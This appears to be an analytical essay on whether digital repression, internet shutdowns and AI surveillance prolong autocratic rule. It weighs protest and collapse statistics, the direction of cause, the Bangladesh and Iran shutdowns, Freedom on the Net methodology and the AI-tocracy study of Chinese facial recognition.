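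In *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2026) reviewed research on censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression, and concluded that researchers do not yet definitively understand their long-term effects on regime stability. On public behavior and attitudes, she quotes an earlier review by Jennifer Earl, Thomas Maher and Jennifer Pan: "virtually every conceivable relationship has been found". Some studies report that information control discourages dissent, while others report a backlash or no effect.

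Much of this research is about China, whose system other governments have struggled to copy. Talgatova attributes China's success partly to an internet industry that domestic companies have long dominated. Russia has tried repeatedly to build a "sovereign internet", with limited results. A finding about Chinese censorship may therefore be weak evidence about the average autocracy in a cross-national sample.

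The debate about AI has a similar gap. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that people often assume AI favors autocracies but less often examine whether it does.

Talgatova also writes that propaganda works best when conditions are stable and people hardly notice it. It loses much of its force in an economic downturn, a public health emergency or a visible crackdown, when people can compare the official account with their own experience. Autocrats are often in the most danger at those times, so control over information might matter less for their survival than for everyday obedience.

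## What divides the two views: protest, the direction of cause and AI

Both sides can accept that autocracies that use more digital repression have somewhat fewer protests. They disagree about how much a regime gains from this, whether repression makes regimes safer or regimes repress more when they are in danger, and whether results from data ending in 2017 still apply now that governments use AI.

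### Does less protest mean longer rule?

Protest brought down 23% of the autocracies that fell between 2001 and 2017, and Frantz and colleagues call it the most significant threat these regimes face. But an autocracy's baseline risk of collapse was only about 3.8% a year, so its yearly chance of falling to protest was about 0.9% (23% of 3.8%).

In the main estimate, one more unit of digital repression lowers the chance that a regime faces any protest in a given year by 4 to 6 points, from 58%. A drop of 4.8 points would be a cut of about 8%. If the number of regimes that fall to protest dropped in the same proportion, the yearly risk of collapse would drop by about 0.07 points:

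3.8 × 0.23 × 0.083 ≈ 0.07

The regime's chance of lasting ten years would rise from 67.9% to 68.4%. Detecting a change that small would take hundreds of thousands of regime-years of data, but Frantz and colleagues had 929.

This calculation assumes that digital repression prevents dangerous and harmless protests at the same rate, which may well be wrong. The yes-or-no measure of protest treats a march by 50 people the same as a national uprising. Neighbors can organize a march by word of mouth, but an uprising needs strangers in many cities to act together, and blocking a platform makes that much harder. If digital repression mainly stops the largest protests, its benefit could be many times greater.

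There is a hint of this in Frantz and colleagues' other measure, the number of protests in a year. They report that it falls by roughly 6% to 10% for each one-unit increase in digital repression. They think it captures large, sustained movements better than the yes-or-no measure does, although it still counts protests rather than people.

Protest can also end a regime indirectly, through elections held amid mass protests, as in Guinea in 2010 and Egypt in 2012. The table shows how much whether digital repression prolongs autocratic rule depends on what it prevents.

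| Assumption | Drop in yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Digital repression has no effect | None | 67.9% |
| 8% fewer regimes fall to protest | 0.07 points | 68.4% |
| 8% fewer regimes fall to protest or lose power in elections | 0.21 points | 69.4% |
| Half as many regimes fall to protest | 0.44 points | 71.0% |
| No regime falls to protest | 0.87 points | 74.3% |

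The third row uses the Foreign Affairs essay's count of 19 regimes that lost power through elections. The working paper describes elections and protests as equally common, which would make the drop about 0.14 points instead.

Even in the last row, the drop is smaller than the 1.24 points in the pooled kernel estimate, so street protest alone cannot explain the full estimate. Either digital repression also protects regimes from elections, coups and other dangers, or part of the estimate is due to confounding or chance.

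The benefit could also be smaller than the proportional calculation suggests if digital repression stops minor protests but not major ones. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023), in *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, report that mass protests in 2022 and 2023 overwhelmed Iran's advanced censorship system and forced the government to cut off service. In China, protests over a deadly fire in Urumqi in November 2022 grew into one of the most open challenges to the Communist Party in decades, despite heavy censorship. The party reversed its COVID-19 policy and stayed in power.

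Frantz and colleagues add that social media makes protest easier to start but may also make it less likely to succeed, because people can gather a crowd without building the organization that sustains a movement. Preventing such protests would reduce unrest but would not necessarily keep a ruler in power longer. To find out which account is right, researchers would need to estimate the effect of digital repression on mass uprisings separately from its effect on small demonstrations.

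### Which way does the cause run?

Governments often restrict the internet because they are already in trouble. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Internet Freedom Under Threat* lists conflict, political unrest, elections and exams as the biggest triggers of shutdowns. Access Now counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since it began keeping records in 2016. In China, too, local unrest led the authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI, as Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) show in *AI-tocracy*.

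If regimes use digital repression mainly when they face unrest, a simple comparison can hide its benefit to them. Suppose, using invented figures, that calm regimes have a 2% yearly risk of collapse and regimes facing unrest have a 12% risk, which digital repression cuts to 8%. If only the regimes facing unrest use it, they will fall four times as often as the others, and repression will appear to make collapse more likely. Adjusting for protest would reduce this bias, but it would also remove some of the benefit from the estimate, because preventing protest is one of the main ways repression is supposed to work.

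The error can also make repression look more protective than it is. The one-year lag in the collapse models keeps the score from reflecting what happens after a regime falls, but it doesn't help when a failing government eases digital repression to calm the public, or loses control of the people who enforce it, a year or more before it falls. The low score then comes before the collapse, but both result from the same weakness.

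Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital repression or state violence came first. Their test doesn't work for regime collapse, because a regime still in power has no past collapses to use as predictors.

Bangladesh shows how yearly scores can mislead. Student-led protests began there in June 2024, and Sheikh Hasina's government responded with violence and repeated shutdowns, including an 11-day restriction on mobile internet in July. More than a thousand people had died by the time her party's leaders fled in early August. Freedom on the Net's reporting year runs from June to May, so its 2025 edition covers both the crackdown and about ten months under the interim government that followed.

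Freedom House's *Bangladesh*, the entry for that year, lowered the score for government control over connectivity by one point because of the shutdowns. It raised six other items by one point each, mostly because of changes after Hasina's fall, such as a more independent telecommunications regulator and less self-censorship. The total rose from 40 to 45, which BSS's *Bangladesh nears India in global internet freedom rankings* (2025) reports as the country's highest in seven years. Anyone who matched that score with the collapse would conclude that the regime fell in a year of unusually high internet freedom.

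Using the previous year's score avoids this mistake but leaves out the July shutdown, which came only weeks before the government fell. Researchers can use yearly data with a one-year lag to test whether routine censorship protects a regime, but not whether cutting off the internet during a crisis does.

Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the October 2026 edition of Freedom on the Net, reports that Bangladesh made the largest gain in internet freedom of any country for the second year in a row and had its first year without a shutdown since 2016. The Gambia has also improved steadily since Yahya Jammeh lost power almost a decade ago. In both countries, the end of a regime led to less digital repression. The change was incomplete in Bangladesh, where more than 280 journalists faced politicized charges as of May 2026, most of them over coverage that the authorities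 considered too favorable to Hasina's party.

Iran's government also cut off the internet during an uprising, but it stayed in power. Protests over the economy began in Tehran and spread across the country in January 2026. The authorities imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days, killed thousands (as many as 30,000 by some estimates) and imprisoned around 50,000. A second shutdown began in February, when the United States and Israel attacked the country, and lasted about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown that Freedom on the Net has recorded. The regime was still in power in May 2026, when the edition's coverage ended. Iran's Freedom on the Net score fell from 13 to 9, according to Radio Farda's Persian-language report on the ranking (2026).

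Neither case shows whether a shutdown helps a government survive. Both governments cut off the internet because they were in danger, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had left it on. The shutdown in Bangladesh may have delayed Hasina's fall, or brought it forward by angering more people. In Iran, mass killing and arrests alone could explain the government's survival, and the longer shutdown was a response to a war rather than an uprising. The armed forces may matter more than either shutdown. Iran's security forces kept firing on protesters, while Bangladesh's military backed the interim government that replaced Hasina. The cross-national models leave out the army's loyalty, among other things.

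Shutdowns during school exams might provide a fairer test, because their dates depend on the school calendar rather than on political danger. Some governments cut off the internet on exam days to stop students from cheating. Researchers could compare protest on those days with protest on similar days when the internet was working. These shutdowns are too short to reveal much about regime collapse, but the comparison could help show whether shutdowns prevent protest.

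### Do the older results apply to AI?

The collapse estimates use data that end in 2017, and the digital repression index has no item on AI surveillance. Freedom on the Net covers AI more directly, but its score doesn't measure AI repression either.

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* scores each country on 21 questions, with nearly 100 subquestions to guide scorers. A country can receive up to 25 points for access to the internet, 35 for freedom from limits on content and 40 for respect for users' rights. A total of 70 or more makes a country "Free", 40 to 69 "Partly Free", and anything lower "Not Free". The use of AI for online surveillance is one of nine subquestions under a question worth six points, so a large increase in it might barely change a country's total. Some of the other points depend on factors other than repression, such as the price of internet access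 and the quality of the network.

In the 2023 edition, Funk and colleagues counted uses of AI separately from the scores. The edition covered 70 countries, home to 88% of the world's internet users, from June 2022 to May 2023.

| Practice | Countries, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| People used generative AI to distort information on political or social issues | At least 16 |
| Laws required or encouraged platforms to remove banned speech with machine learning | At least 22 |
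| The authorities restricted internet connections | At least 16 |
| The government blocked websites with political, social or religious content | 41 |
| Progovernment commentators manipulated online discussion | At least 47 |

The first figure covers AI use by politicians and campaigns as well as by governments. It includes the United States, where accounts linked to rival Republican campaigns shared AI-generated content about each other, and Pakistan, where the former prime minister Imran Khan posted an AI-generated video while in conflict with the military. Funk and colleagues think the figure is probably an undercount, because AI-generated material is hard to verify. The second figure, 22, is given as 21 in the report's online summary. It includes countries whose laws never mention AI but set deadlines so short that platforms can meet them only with automated systems. Some of the countries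 counted, such as India, are not autocracies.

These counts show that governments and politicians were using AI for censorship and propaganda by 2023, although older methods were still more common. They don't show that any regime lasted longer as a result. To test that, researchers would have to follow governments with and without the tools in use for many years and compare how often they fell.

It is also unclear which side AI helps more. Funk and colleagues note that chatbots trained on the global internet can give people in closed countries information that their governments suppress. China's regulators responded by ordering Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their services, and Chinese chatbots have refused to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Dragu and Lupu's model is most favorable to governments that can keep such tools out, which many of the weaker autocracies in the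 cross-national data may be unable to do.

The 2026 edition covers only 38 countries, after Freedom House paused its work on 34 others. Vesteinsson writes that the 38 represent a range of regions, regime types and internet controls, so they are not a random sample. Conditions worsened in 16 countries (42%) and improved in eight (21%). In 2023, they worsened in 41% and improved in 29%. The smaller share of improvements may reflect a real change, or it may be because countries that were improving were dropped from the report. A fair comparison would use only countries that both editions cover.

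Freedom House has also changed how it produces the scores. For each country, it used to train at least one outside researcher or organization to draft the scores and a full report, and regional meetings then reviewed the scores. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report that cuts in US government funding ended work with local researchers across all the countries. Staff now write the summaries and consult independent experts on only some of them. A small change in a country's score could therefore come from the new process.

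The reduced sample is a greater problem for research on survival. Even if all 38 countries were autocracies, which they are not, the baseline risk would produce only about 1.4 collapses a year.

Shutdowns have also changed since 2017, which is another reason to be cautious about the older results. A complete blackout harms banks, businesses and officials as well as protesters, which limits how long a government can sustain one. By May 2026, Iranian providers were selling access to the global internet at five times the normal price to customers who accepted surveillance. Russia has a list of approved services that are meant to keep working during shutdowns, though people reported that some of them failed in May 2026. If governments can limit the harm to banks, businesses and officials, they may be able to sustain blackouts for longer than any government in the 2001 to 2017 data could.

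The closest statistical test of AI surveillance comes from within China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues matched records of local unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. They used 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. Unrest led to more purchases, which reduced later unrest.

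Places with more unrest buy more facial recognition technology, so a simple comparison would make it look useless or harmful. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, since people are more likely to protest when it is good. Good weather led to less additional unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the cross-national protest estimates, because local governments don't control the weather. However, the record of unrest comes from news reports, so if the places that bought more surveillance also suppressed more news, some of the apparent decline in unrest would reflect less reporting.

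The study could not measure regime survival, because the Communist Party governed every locality throughout the period. Whether less local unrest prolongs the party's rule depends on the same uncertain link between protest and collapse. China also has unusually strong AI companies and police, so a poorer autocracy that bought the same cameras might get much less from them.

In a companion study that compares countries, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that China is more likely than other countries to export surveillance AI. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest, but there was no similar pattern in purchases of AI from the United States. The imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. This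 decline is not a measure of regime survival, since institutions can get worse under a ruler who soon falls. The direction of cause is also hard to establish, because unrest might lead a government both to buy cameras and to weaken the courts or elections.

No cross-national study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI surveillance prevents regime collapse. A study using data from 2018 onward would still have few collapses to analyze. At the baseline risk, about a dozen of the 47 surviving regimes in Frantz and colleagues' sample would have fallen by the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of the earlier number, which was already too small to give a clear answer.
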